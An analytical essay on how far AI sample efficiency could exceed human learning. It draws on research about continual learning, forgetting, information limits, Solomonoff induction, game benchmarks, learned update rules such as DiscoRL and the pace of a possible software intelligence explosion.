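If skills transfer only partly, developers need practice material for each kind of work. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that models have improved much more slowly at using a computer than at writing code because computer tasks are less "grindable", meaning that developers can't as easily run thousands of attempts in parallel, each from the same starting point. Developers can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project, but if they sent a thousand agents to Amazon's checkout page, Amazon would detect and block them. Verifying the results is not the obstacle, since a program can easily check whether an order went through or a tax form reached the tax office.

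Grinding also lets developers tell which action caused a success, because the attempts differ only in what the model did. An election campaign or a new company produces one result after months or years, and nobody can rerun it with one decision changed. Patel concludes that an AI would need to be sample-efficient to become good at such work. For computer use, developers can avoid this problem by building copies of common websites and applications, and Patel expects rapid progress once AIs can write good copies themselves.

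Scores on *OSWorld* (2024), a benchmark of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop software, fit that forecast. When it appeared, people completed about 72% of the tasks and the best model 12%. Anthropic reported 61.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and 72.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The tasks run on virtual machines that can be reset, and a script checks the result, so models can practice them repeatedly, as easily as coding problems. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well models handle live websites that change and block automated visitors.

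They also don't establish that repetition caused the improvement. Patel says progress was also slow because good visual material is scarcer in pretraining data and images fill the context window quickly. Developers may have made progress on either problem. A better test of his theory would compare two tasks that are equally easy to check and use the same kind of input, where developers can rerun only one of them.

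### Learning without forgetting

An AI that learned from its work would also have to keep what it already knew. In the table's imitation column, training on mathematical solutions cut the model's score for following instructions from 69.2% to 42.3%. Some of the loss may come from a change in how the model writes answers. When Huan and colleagues trained it on solutions without long reasoning, the common-sense score fell only to 66.1%, though instruction-following still dropped to 41.4%.

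Catastrophic forgetting happens because the same weights serve many purposes, and a training step reduces error only on the data in front of it. Take a network with a single weight w, where an old task works best at w = 2 and a new one at w = 5. Training on the new task alone moves w to 5 and ruins the old skill. One remedy penalises changes to weights that mattered before. If k is the strength of the penalty, training minimises

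(w − 5)² + k(w − 2)²

and settles at w = (5 + 2k) / (1 + k). With k = 1 this is 3.5, and with k = 9 it is 2.3, which protects the old task but leaves the new one mostly unlearned. A large network has room to satisfy many tasks at once, so the conflict is less severe, but it doesn't disappear. *RoCo-ACE* (2026), which proposes a method of its own, finds that existing methods tend to favour either adding new knowledge or keeping the old.

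IBM describes this kind of penalty as one of the standard approaches to continual learning, along with adding new parts to the network and replay, which mixes old material into the new. Replay works, but developers have to store or regenerate the old material and train on it again. Low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of extra weights, is cheaper, but *Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research that found it still causes some forgetting. The paper also cites evidence that fine-tuning teaches unfamiliar facts slowly and makes a model more likely to invent others.

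The brain seems to avoid the conflict by using two systems. The hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and keeps them fairly separate, while the neocortex changes slowly. Google's Titans is similarly divided, according to Transformer. A small memory module changes its own weights during use whenever something surprising happens, while the main network stays frozen. Nested Learning, which Google presented in November 2025, extends this to several speeds, so some parts of the network change quickly, others slowly, and the deepest hardly at all.

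Google tested Nested Learning in a prototype called Hope. According to IBM, Hope predicted text better than a standard Transformer and scored higher on common-sense questions. Hope and Titans also beat some rival designs at finding a particular item in a long text. These tests measure prediction and memory within one text, not whether a model can learn one job this month and another next month without forgetting the first. Gabe Goodhart of IBM says the results don't resolve the problem of forgetting.

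Test-time training, which changes a model's weights for each new problem, helped a great deal on the first ARC-AGI puzzles. But a system can discard those changes after each puzzle, so the results don't show that such updates can accumulate safely.

Another approach moves what a model learned from its context into its weights. Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, wrote 75 invented news items and 375 questions about their consequences. One item defined the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y)·y, and a question asked for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Models with at least 3 billion weights answered well when the item was in their context but badly after fine-tuning on it. The researchers then had each model write questions about the news, answer them with the item in context, and train on those questions and answers. The larger models came close to their in-context scores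 in mathematics and coding but improved less in the other subjects.

When Park and colleagues placed the news item before each practice question, the models learned almost nothing, because they could get the answer from the text above and there was little error left to change the weights. Fine-tuning also sometimes made a model worse at using the same news when it appeared in context. Practice material helps mainly with the facts it covers. Chaudhry and colleagues found that models trained on generated inferences about one set of facts got no benefit on another set, so a deployed system would have to keep writing material about whatever it had just learned.

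No published study has yet shown a large model improving steadily over months of varied work without losing its old skills or needing engineers to choose what it should learn.

### Six months in a context window

Some researchers think models can do without continual learning. As Patel describes their argument, new employees often take six months to become useful, so a model could learn a job without changing its weights if its context window could hold six months of experience. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI calls continual learning an "algorithmic nerd snipe", a puzzle that gets more attention from researchers than its importance deserves, and expects larger systems to achieve the same effect. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has said the problem may be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

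Six months of work is about 1,040 hours. Someone who heard or read 150 words a minute throughout would take in 9.4 million words, or 12.5 million tokens. The largest context windows that Transformer mentions hold 1 to 2 million tokens. A 2-million-token window would fill up in about four weeks, and much sooner if the model had to look at a screen. Context windows could easily grow sixfold within a few years. A model could also summarise its experience or search its old notes, as many systems already do.

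Using a long context window well may be harder than building one. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues left out seven eighths of the documents in their largest in-context tests, partly because longer contexts caused interference. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* also found that some models reasoned worse as the prompt filled with irrelevant facts. Amodei told Patel that a model can perform worse when a company serves it with longer contexts than it was trained on. Patel takes this as a sign that skills learned on short tasks don't fully carry over to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into the remark.

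Patel also argues that people compress their experiences instead of storing each one at full length, and he thinks this helps them generalise. The experiments with reversed facts seem to contradict him, because the full text in the context was more useful than the compressed version in the weights. The grammar experiments support him, because compression should find a pattern that runs through hundreds of examples. Learning a job requires both specific facts and general patterns, so a good system would probably need to keep some particular experiences available and gradually absorb the patterns they share.

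Companies may not want weights that change during use, even if they solve the technical problems. Customers expect a system that worked yesterday to work today, as Goodhart points out, and hostile users could deliberately teach it bad behaviour. But copies of a model can pool what they learn in shared weights, which they can't do with private contexts. Suppose a model handles a million bookkeeping sessions a day and learns a thousandth as much from each as a trainee would. If the lessons didn't overlap, it would still gain as much each day as a trainee does from a thousand sessions, so it could become an excellent bookkeeper within weeks despite its lower sample efficiency.

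## How much better than a human a learner could be

Each example contains only so much information, which limits how much any learner can get out of it, even if many copies of a model pool their lessons.

Suppose a learner has to find which of 1,048,576 equally likely hypotheses is true, and can ask only yes-or-no questions. The best question divides the remaining hypotheses in half, so each answer eliminates half of them. Since 1,048,576 is 2²⁰, twenty such answers leave one hypothesis. Nineteen can't always be enough, because nineteen answers can come out in only 524,288 different ways, too few to give every hypothesis its own pattern. In general,

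answers needed ≥ log₂(number of hypotheses)

An answer that eliminates half the possibilities carries one bit of information. If a person gets half a bit from each answer, they need about 40 answers, and even a perfect learner would be only twice as efficient. A learner could be ten times as efficient as people on this problem only if people get a tenth of a bit or less from each answer.

Even the twofold gain may not be available. A person who gets half a bit per answer might be asking lopsided questions, to which the answer is "yes" only 11% of the time, and could learn faster by asking better ones. But if the questions are good and 11% of the answers are wrong, each answer also carries only half a bit, and no learner can reliably succeed with many fewer than 40 answers. So someone who learns slowly from unreliable experience may already be close to the limit.

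A better prior lowers the limit. A learner that knows that the answer is among 1,024 of the hypotheses needs only ten questions. If that knowledge might be wrong, the learner could first ask whether the answer is among those 1,024, and would then need 11 questions in total if it is and 21 if it isn't.

### Choosing what to learn from

A learner can gain far more by choosing its own examples than by getting more information out of each one. Suppose an alarm goes off above some temperature, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a learner wants to find that threshold to within 0.001. Each test shows only whether the alarm sounds at one temperature. If the temperatures are random, then after n tests the nearest ones on either side of the threshold are typically about 1/n away, so the learner needs about 1,000 tests.

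A learner that chooses the temperatures can start at 0.5, then test the middle of whichever half contains the threshold, and keep halving the interval this way. After ten tests, the remaining interval is 1/1,024 wide. The advantage grows with the precision required. Finding the threshold to within a millionth takes about a million random tests, compared with 20 chosen ones.

This doesn't break the earlier limit, because picking one of about 1,000 intervals still takes ten bits. The learner with random tests wastes most of those tests on temperatures where it could already predict the result. Choosing which tests to run doesn't always help, though. Anyone who can try only one key at a time needs about 500 attempts on average to find which of 1,000 identical-looking keys opens a lock.

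People also choose what to try next, so doing so would give a machine an advantage only where it chose better or could run experiments that people couldn't. For example, a mechanic who tests the middle of a faulty cable first is already using the efficient method.

### Solomonoff induction

The ideal learner that one of Knoche's commenters mentioned dates from the 1960s, when the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described it. Each computer program is a hypothesis about where the learner's data come from, and a program ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit of length halves the weight. The learner drops every program whose output contradicts the data so far, and predicts what comes next by a weighted vote of the rest. Write M(x) for the total weight of the programs that fit the data x:

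M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p whose output begins with x

If the data come from a program K bits long, that program is never ruled out, so M(x) never falls below 2^(−K). The learner makes a mistake whenever it gives less than half its probability to the bit that comes next. Each mistake cuts M(x) by more than half, and M(x) starts at no more than 1, so there can be at most K mistakes. A learner facing data from a 1,000-bit program would make at most 1,000 mistakes, even if the data went on forever.

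Nobody can build this learner, because no computer can work out the weights exactly. Some programs run forever without producing their next bit, and no general procedure can identify them all. Practical learners can only approximate this learner. The weights also depend on the programming language, since a rule that takes ten bits to write in one language might take 500 in another. The choice of language matters a great deal when there is little data.

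The ideal also shows that a learner could improve on humans most where a short program can generate what has to be learned. A short program can do this for the consequences of a physical law, but not for a company's customer list. Suppose a language has 2,000 basic words whose sounds give no clue to their meanings. Any learner has to meet practically all of them at least once. If a person needs to meet each word ten times to remember it, no machine can learn the vocabulary with much less than a tenth of the person's data. A machine might be able to improve more on the person in learning the grammar, because one rule covers many sentences.

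### What a falling apple could teach

In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would have general relativity as a hypothesis "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple", though it might still prefer Newton's mechanics. It might guess the theory from a single frame showing a bent blade of grass. According to a summary from a later rerun of his essays, the story illustrates his view that even Einstein used evidence inefficiently.

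titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, took the passage as a claim about deduction and tried to prove it wrong. titotal grants that the first few images would teach a superintelligence a great deal. From two pictures of a slightly rotated apple, it might work out that the red patch is a solid object in three dimensions. A few more would suggest that the apple falls with constant acceleration. After that, each frame adds less, and the two-thousandth adds almost nothing. More pixels don't necessarily help either, since a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on records hardly more than a cheap one.

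The larger problem is that the video contains almost no evidence about why the apple falls. Newton's theory says that all masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side don't visibly move toward each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which would move each apple about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds (titotal's own figure is roughly ten times smaller). A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder than the other apple does. To explain the fall by Newton's theory, the superintelligence would have to suppose that something offscreen is about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view. It would be simpler to suppose that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship, or that the ground pulls on objects for some other reason.

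Physicists distinguished between these explanations with purpose-built equipment. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between balls using a 160-kilogram weight and a delicate balance in a case that kept out the wind. Evidence for general relativity came from the orbit of Mercury and from starlight that bent by 1.75 arcseconds, about a two-thousandth of a degree, as it passed the Sun. titotal also gave readers pictures of an apple and some grass to study, then revealed that both were computer graphics made by software that contained neither theory of gravity.

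If two theories give every frame the same probability, no number of frames can change the odds between them, however clever the learner is. So titotal is right that the video couldn't favour general relativity. But Yudkowsky wrote only that the theory would be a hypothesis under consideration, and Solomonoff's learner, before it sees any data, gives some weight to every theory that a program can express. Read that way, the claim is nearly trivial, because a theory that starts with a tiny weight and never gains any is of no practical use. The summary's more modest suggestion, that one could recognise constant acceleration almost at once, is more plausible. Any three positions fit some constant acceleration, so the fourth frame is the first that can test the idea.

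Zahavy (2026) draws a different lesson from general relativity in *LLMs can't jump*. He argues that theories of discovery as data compression fail when observations are scarce, as they were for Einstein, and that language models lack a way to generate new explanatory hypotheses. Einstein's success shows that a person can make great progress with few new observations. But he started with the theories of Newton and Maxwell and could use Riemann's geometry, so he had far fewer hypotheses to search than the superintelligence with a webcam. A machine with better priors about which theories are worth trying might make such progress more often, but it would still need evidence from telescopes and eclipses to find out whether its theories were right.

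### How much room lies above the brain

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate that AI software could improve by about 13 orders of magnitude. About 5 of these would make training as efficient as a human lifetime of learning, and about 8 more would take it beyond that.

They measure efficiency by computation. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, 30 years of life, or about 10⁹ seconds, comes to 10²⁴ operations. They assume that training a future GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ operations, which is 100,000 times as many, and that each would be about as useful as one in a brain.

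The 8 orders of magnitude beyond human learning are the middle of a range from 4 to 12. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, later published a list of the components:

| Source of improvement | Gain in training efficiency |
|---|---|
| More data for the size of the network | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More time spent on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
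| Better-quality material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The low figures multiply to about 7,000 and the high ones to about 90 trillion, or roughly 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden reduced the top of the range to 10, partly because some of the gains may overlap. They also estimated that AI learning is 2 to 6 orders of magnitude behind human learning, which brings the total to 6 to 16.

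Some of these items are better supported than others. The physical constraints on the brain are real. Signals cross it slowly, a synapse changes only in response to nearby activity, and, unlike an artificial network, the brain can't use one set of connections in several places at once. But nobody knows how much these constraints limit learning. The figure for human variation comes from a rough calculation in which doubling the computation in a lifetime of learning corresponds to a gain of about 30 IQ points, so a gain of 100 points would take ten times the computation.

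None of these figures is an estimate of sample efficiency, and the change behind the largest one would make sample efficiency worse. The brain has around 10¹⁴ synapses but receives only about 10⁹ data points in 30 years, if each second counts as one. Under the scaling law for language models, a network should have about 20 tokens of training data per weight, so the brain is far too big for its data. A much smaller network could reach the same performance with about 4.5 orders of magnitude less computation, but according to the corrected version of the law, it would need about seven times as much data.

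This saving also depends on the arbitrary choice of one data point per second. With a thousand per second, the same formula gives a saving of about 50 times instead of tens of thousands of times. The formula comes from Transformers trained on text, and a brain may follow a quite different one.

Several other items would not give a machine an advantage over a person in a fair test of learning. Better material would help the person too, and someone learning a new task can also ignore irrelevant material. Coordination lets copies pool their examples but doesn't reduce the total they need. That leaves freedom from physical constraints, human variation and a better algorithm, whose estimated factors multiply to between 27 and 30,000. If these gains reduced the number of examples needed as much as the computation, a machine could reach the tenfold lead that counts here as "far beyond human level".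 But Davidson and Houlden say their estimate of the limits involves a fair amount of guesswork, and they give no evidence that the same factors apply to examples.

The total is also much larger than any improvement so far. Davidson and Houlden cite an Epoch finding that the efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2 rose a hundredfold in three years, and say that Epoch found no examples of much bigger gains. A reader of the earlier estimate doubted that better schooling would do much to shorten human learning as a whole, because children spend much of their first decade building a general picture of the world, and evolution has had a long time to improve at least the first few years of that.

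### Is the brain already near its limits?

In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell argues that the brain is close to several physical limits on any computer. Sending a signal along a wire takes a minimum amount of energy, and the brain consists mostly of wiring. Cannell estimates that the brain uses at most about ten times the minimum energy for a machine of its size. A graphics card with similar computing power draws about 300 watts, compared with the brain's 10.

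The brain could be smaller, perhaps by a factor of ten in radius, but at the same power and without active cooling its surface would then reach about 900°C. The brain is also a million times slower than a computer chip. Cannell explains this slowness as a good use of a small energy budget. A brain-like machine running at a million cycles a second would draw about 10 kilowatts, and one running at a billion would draw about 10 megawatts. For the same power, a slow machine can use far more memory than a fast one, and a learner needs memory to store what it has experienced.

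If he is right, matching the brain would use up most of the improvement that ordinary computer hardware has left, leaving less room for a sudden leap afterwards. This is a good objection to the view that AI will become millions of times more energy-efficient than people. It also weakens the part of Davidson's estimate that assumes machines can avoid the brain's physical constraints, because some of those constraints apply to machines too.

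However, energy per operation is different from examples per skill, and Cannell lists data efficiency as a separate measure. A company can also train its models on more than the brain's 10 watts. Suppose a learner could halve the examples it needed by doing a thousand times as much computation on each. It would draw 10 kilowatts on hardware as efficient as the brain, about as much as a few electric ovens. On hardware that used 30 times as much energy per operation, it would draw 300 kilowatts, which a data centre can easily supply. Energy limits therefore affect the cost of better learning much more than whether it is possible.

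### How much people differ

If some people learned ten times faster than others from the same lessons, that would be direct evidence that a learner can be much better than the typical human. *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (Koedinger et al., 2023) looked for such differences in 1.3 million observations of students using online practice systems for mathematics, science and languages. It estimated how much each student already knew and how much they improved with each practice problem.

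Students differed a lot in what they knew at the start but improved at surprisingly similar rates. Those in the lower half of a course began at about 55% correct, and those in the upper half at about 75%. Both groups typically gained about 0.1 in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) with each problem. At that rate, a student who starts at 55% needs about 12 problems to reach 80%, and one who starts at 75% needs about three. This difference comes entirely from what each student knew beforehand, though a teacher might conclude that one learns four times as fast as the other.

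*Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* reports a similar pattern among chemistry students at two-year colleges. In more than 612,000 interactions with an online course, students' initial knowledge of math-heavy topics varied widely. But their learning rate depended very little on their preparation in mathematics or on how much mathematics a topic required.

These results give some support to Yudkowsky's claim that the village idiot and Einstein are close together, at least for learning ability. But people who enrol in a course are more alike than adults in general. The software also divides the subject into small skills, chooses the problems and explains mistakes, so a student who is unusually good at deciding what to study, or at noticing a pattern nobody has pointed out, would have little chance to get ahead. Einstein's advantage may have come mostly from abilities like these.

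The results also can't show whether people are close to the limit of how fast anything could learn. Everyone might learn at a similar rate because human brains share a design that a machine could easily beat, or because no learner could get much more out of a single practice problem.

### Games with the same amount of practice

Video games allow a more direct comparison, since a machine can get about as much practice as a person. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, gave their system about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, roughly as long as the people in their comparison had practiced. The system started each game with random weights, whereas the people already knew about ladders, doors and enemies.

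EfficientZero V2 uses model-based reinforcement learning. Before each move, it searches through its own predictions of the game, then trains itself to choose the most promising actions without a search. Old experience can mislead a system that is improving quickly, because it records the rewards of worse play. So Wang and colleagues have the system return to old situations and estimate what it could achieve in them now, which helps it learn more from the same two hours of play.

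By the end, the system scored higher than people on 15 of the 26 games. Its median score was about 1.29, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a person scores 1. It scored 400 in Breakout against a person's 30, and about 62,000 in Asterix against 8,500. In some other games it failed almost completely. It scored 100 in Private Eye, where people averaged nearly 70,000, about 2,000 in Seaquest against 42,000, and 0 in Freeway.

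Many of the system's best games reward speed and precision, which a machine has without much learning. Freeway gives no reward until the chicken has crossed the whole road, and random play scores zero, so the system may never have discovered the goal, which a person can guess from seeing a chicken and a road. The scores also don't show how little practice the system would have needed to match people on the 15 games it played well, so they can't establish a tenfold lead.

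Two systems called Dreamer also practise inside a learned model, in the much larger world of Minecraft. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to find a diamond. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that the earlier Dreamer learned to do it from scratch in up to 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at Minecraft's usual 20 updates a second. Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), learned from recordings alone, without playing the real game during training. It clearly outperformed an earlier OpenAI system that also learned from recordings, using a hundredth of the data. These results don't show how Dreamer compares with a human beginner, because the 20-minute figure is for people who already know the game.

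A system with better priors can come much closer to people's learning efficiency. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games. EMPA, which came up in the debate over Knoche's essay, is a program with built-in notions of objects and goals. It chooses its own data by bringing together objects that it hasn't yet seen in contact. Its learning efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's, higher or lower, on 79 of the games, and better than theirs on about two thirds. A standard deep-learning system was over 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games.

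EMPA had considerable help. It received a list of objects and their positions, where people saw only a screen, and its hypotheses were written in the same language the researchers had used to write the games. Even so, a game with ten kinds of object could have over 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible descriptions, and if all were equally likely, telling them apart would take at least 125 yes-or-no answers. People usually learn these games within several hundred actions. One action can reveal more than a single yes-or-no answer would, so fewer than 125 actions could be enough, but players also have to spend many actions just moving around. Some of these games might therefore be impossible to learn in a tenth of the actions people need.

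Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) ran the opposite experiment in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, taking priors away from people. Players slowed down about elevenfold when the main object cues disappeared together. The researchers also changed the cues one at a time. About 120 people played each version.

| Change to the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes |
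| Arrow keys reversed | about 3 minutes |
| Screen turned so that gravity pulls sideways | about 3 minutes |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Background looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| Objects carry misleading pictures | 6.1 minutes |
| Platforms and ladders no longer look alike | 7.6 minutes |
| Objects hidden among identical-looking decoys | 7.7 minutes |
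| All the main object cues removed | 20 minutes |

General assumptions, such as that distinct objects are worth investigating and that similar-looking things behave alike, helped people more than knowing what a key or a spike is for. Infants acquire these general assumptions first. In a simpler game that a learning agent could also finish, people took about 3,000 actions with ordinary pictures and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones, while the agent took about 4 million with either. The unfamiliar pictures roughly halved people's advantage, but the agent still needed about 600 times as many actions as they did.

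A machine is therefore more likely to beat people by a wide margin on tasks where human priors are useless or wrong. Dubey and colleagues built one such game, with a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in the empty space around them. All 30 players assumed they had to reach the princess and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

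## How quickly a much better learning method could be found

If the data needed to reach a given result falls by a factor of r every year, a gap of G closes in

t = ln G / ln r years

A 100,000-fold gap, which is within the range given earlier for flexible abilities, would close in about 10.5 years if learning methods improved threefold a year, or in 5 years if they improved tenfold a year. If research ran ten times faster, each threefold improvement would take about five weeks, and the gap would close in roughly a year.

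| Pace of improvement | Closing a gap of 650 | Closing a gap of 100,000 | From parity to a tenfold lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | 5.9 years | 10.5 years | 2.1 years |
| Tenfold a year | 2.8 years | 5 years | 1 year |
| Threefold a year, with research ten times faster | 7 months | 1 year | 2.5 months |

Closing a 100,000-fold gap with people takes five tenfold improvements, and getting "far beyond human level", as defined here, takes only one more. At a steady pace, that last step takes a fifth as long as catching up. At a threefold improvement each year, it takes 2.1 years, which is "rapid" by the definition used here even if research never speeds up.

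But the threefold rate is an estimate for computation, and there is no agreed rate for data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists several estimates of how fast better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability, including threefold a year for pretraining, and 3.5-fold and tenfold a year for the whole of training. If a threefold saving came equally from smaller networks and less text, the text needed would fall only 1.7-fold a year (the square root of three), and a 100,000-fold gap would take 21 years to close. If the saving came from using chips better, the text needed wouldn't fall. Ensembles use more computation to save data, so they would count as a step backwards by this measure.

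Tom Davidson adds in his Forethought essay that much of the measured saving may come from better training material. Better material can help a model learn more from the same amount of training without improving its learning method.

### Would a method found on digital tasks work elsewhere?

Davidson thinks a method AIs develop on digital tasks would also work on real jobs, because learning algorithms usually transfer to new fields even though trained networks usually don't. Besides AlphaZero, he cites the Transformer, which researchers developed for text and now also handles images, sound and robot control. Similarly, people learn string theory with brains that evolved for hunting on the savanna.

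A company would also have an advantage over evolution, which didn't select the brain's algorithm for how well it transfers to new kinds of task. Developers could design a method using code and mathematics, test it on World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and a government's IT system, and revise it until it worked on all of them.

AlphaZero and the Transformer show that an algorithm can learn in a new field, but not that it can do so from little data. AlphaZero needed millions of games of Go, and it works only where a program can calculate what each move leads to, so it could not learn to run a restaurant. When Google researchers applied the Transformer to images in 2020, it did slightly worse than older image networks after training on about a million pictures, and overtook them only with many millions. The older networks are built to assume that nearby pixels belong together,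 which the Transformer had to learn.

An algorithm can often learn from less data because it assumes something about the problem, but an assumption that helps with pictures may be useless for tax law. A method that is efficient because of its assumptions is therefore less likely to work on other subjects than one that is efficient because it uses more computation.

The brain is Davidson's best example, because it learns from little data in many fields. But these fields make the brain look somewhat better at learning than it is, because universities only teach subjects that people can learn. People invented string theory, for example, wrote its textbooks and chose its notation, so a human brain was bound to be able to learn it.

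### Learning rules found by machines

DiscoRL, a system from Google DeepMind, provides a more direct test. A reinforcement-learning agent changes its weights according to an update rule, which researchers normally write by hand. DiscoRL uses a second network, the teacher, as the rule, and trains the teacher too. Write θ for the agent's weights and η for the teacher's:

θ′ = θ − α · ∇L(θ, η)

η′ = η + β · ∇R(θ′)

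In the first line, the teacher takes the agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input and outputs targets for the agent. L measures how far the agent is from those targets, and the agent moves a small step closer. In the second line, R is the reward the agent then earns, and the outer search changes the teacher in the direction that would have increased R. (α and β are step sizes, and each ∇ is the slope with respect to the weights being changed.) The teacher starts with random weights, so its first targets are useless. After the search, developers freeze the teacher and use it to train new agents from scratch.

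*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes a machine search for learning rules that used only toy environments and got what the paper calls "non-trivial" results on Atari. About five years later, *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) reported that machine-discovered rules matched or beat the best human-written ones on a number of benchmarks. A rule discovered on 57 Atari games also worked on two other families of games with quite different screens and controls, and it could train agents much larger than those used to discover it. The rules improved as the search covered more games and more varied ones.

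Others have had uneven results with the released rule, Disco103. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) used it to train small agents on six human-designed games and compared it with DQN, a hand-written method from the 2010s. Disco103 did better on two games and worse on four. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Disco103, because DeepMind discovered the rule with larger agents that learned from images over far more steps.

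*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) tests the learning rule Disco103 on a kind of problem absent from its discovery, in which agents train alongside partners that are also learning. The rule transferred, though not always quickly. In short training runs on a navigation task, the team's score rose, but the agent did slightly worse than before when paired with its partner's original, untrained version. After eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook a standard hand-written method. In a cooking game, agents trained by the standard method did well with their usual partners but scored only 3.0 with unfamiliar ones, compared with 10.0 for agents trained by Disco103.

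None of this shows that DiscoRL needs much less data than other methods. In its published Atari test, each agent trained for 200 million steps. Even if a step is a single frame, that is over five weeks of continuous play at 60 frames a second. EfficientZero V2 and the people it was compared with had about two hours.

DiscoRL helps answer one objection to Davidson's plan. A reader of Dwarkesh Patel's site called it circular to expect systems without human-like learning to work out human-like learning. Another replied that an inefficient system can still find an efficient one, and that the search will merely be expensive. DeepMind's search began with a random teacher and used 2,048 specialised processor cores for 60 hours, and an earlier version of the rule took about 34 billion steps of play to reach its best form. But DeepMind had to run the search only once, and anyone can now use the result.

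The first reader answered that evolution produced efficiency through a different kind of system, not by making an inefficient one work harder. This is a reasonable limit on what DiscoRL shows, because its search can change how a network learns from rewards but can't replace the network with a different kind of system.

Searches of this kind are also getting cheap enough for individuals. Gaspard, an independent researcher, used about 616 hours of graphics-card time to train a teacher on sixteen games whose physics and rewards came from random neural networks. In tests, the trained teacher beat its untrained version on all 26 games but lost to DQN on every game designed by humans.

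Another way to find improvements is to have language-model agents write code and run experiments. Prime Intellect's agents cut the training steps in the NanoGPT speedrun by only 2%. People in the Slowrun cut data use by far more, but they started from a training recipe that nobody had tuned for limited text.

### Inventions without textbooks

Once AIs invent important new techniques, they face the "paradigm tax" described earlier, because poor learners struggle with ideas that no human has written about. Davidson expects early inventions on the scale of the Transformer, along with new programming languages and new ways of organising research. Other AIs could write examples to learn from, but models often learn less from AI-written text than from human text.

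Davidson also expects data quality to become a problem. Companies now pay experts to demonstrate their work. OpenAI reportedly hired over 100 former investment bankers, at around $150 an hour, to build financial models. These demonstrations teach an AI skills that people already have, so they stop helping once it is better than the best expert, a level Davidson calls the human-quality ceiling. Above it, AIs have to create better examples than any that exist, perhaps by thinking for a long time about each one. He thinks they can, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it.

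Davidson argues that neither difficulty would stop progress from accelerating. Suppose AI would otherwise take four months to get from human level to somewhat above it, and one month from there to superintelligence. If everything takes 50% longer, the stages last six months and six weeks, so the second is still much shorter than the first. He would be surprised if the two difficulties together made the explosion take more than twice as long.

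The calculation assumes that the handicap is the same at each stage. If it multiplied the first stage by 1.5 and the second by 8, they would last six and eight months, so progress would slow down. The handicap might well grow, since each new technique could be further from anything people have written about. It might also shrink as AIs get better at learning, since an AI that could master an idea from one paper wouldn't have the handicap at all. Davidson adds that people wouldn't have ten years' experience of a brand-new technique either, and that thousands of copies of a model could practise it in parallel.

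A commenter on the essay raised a more serious problem. Good research depends on taste, a sense of which ideas are worth trying, and in a changing field researchers have to keep updating their taste from a few results. The commenter thinks there is a good chance that, until AIs learn about as efficiently as people, AI research can't accelerate without more hardware. If so, developers have to match human learning efficiency through ordinary research before any acceleration can help them. Davidson would presumably reply that AIs can make up for poor taste by running more experiments, so it matters how much compute each experiment takes.

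### Experiments at full scale

Companies use much more computation on experiments than on training the models they release. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. Experiments need little computation when a small model is enough to test whether an idea will work in a large one, but often it isn't. Another study they cite found that pretraining methods improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and 1.5-fold a year at small scale. Over five years, those rates compound to about 98-fold for large models and 8-fold for small ones.

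So part of the past progress seems to have depended on companies having ever more hardware. In a software intelligence explosion, hardware hardly grows. Davidson considers the possibility that progress would be half as fast if training computation stayed constant. That would halve r, his measure of how much software improves with more research effort. (It is unrelated to the r at the start of this section.) Each improvement comes sooner than the last only if r is above 1. An r of 1.5 would fall to 0.75, so each improvement would take longer than the last and the explosion would fizzle out.

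The compute objection is weaker for research on sample efficiency, because training on little data takes little computation even when the network is huge. Branwen's proposed test would train 10 trillion weights on 100 million words, or about 133 million tokens. At six operations per weight per token, one pass through the text takes 8 × 10²¹ operations. Developers could make about 70 passes with the computation DeepMind used to train Chinchilla in 2022. The largest companies could afford many experiments like this. They would still have to find out whether the method worked for everything a general model has to do, and the network would need a lot of memory.

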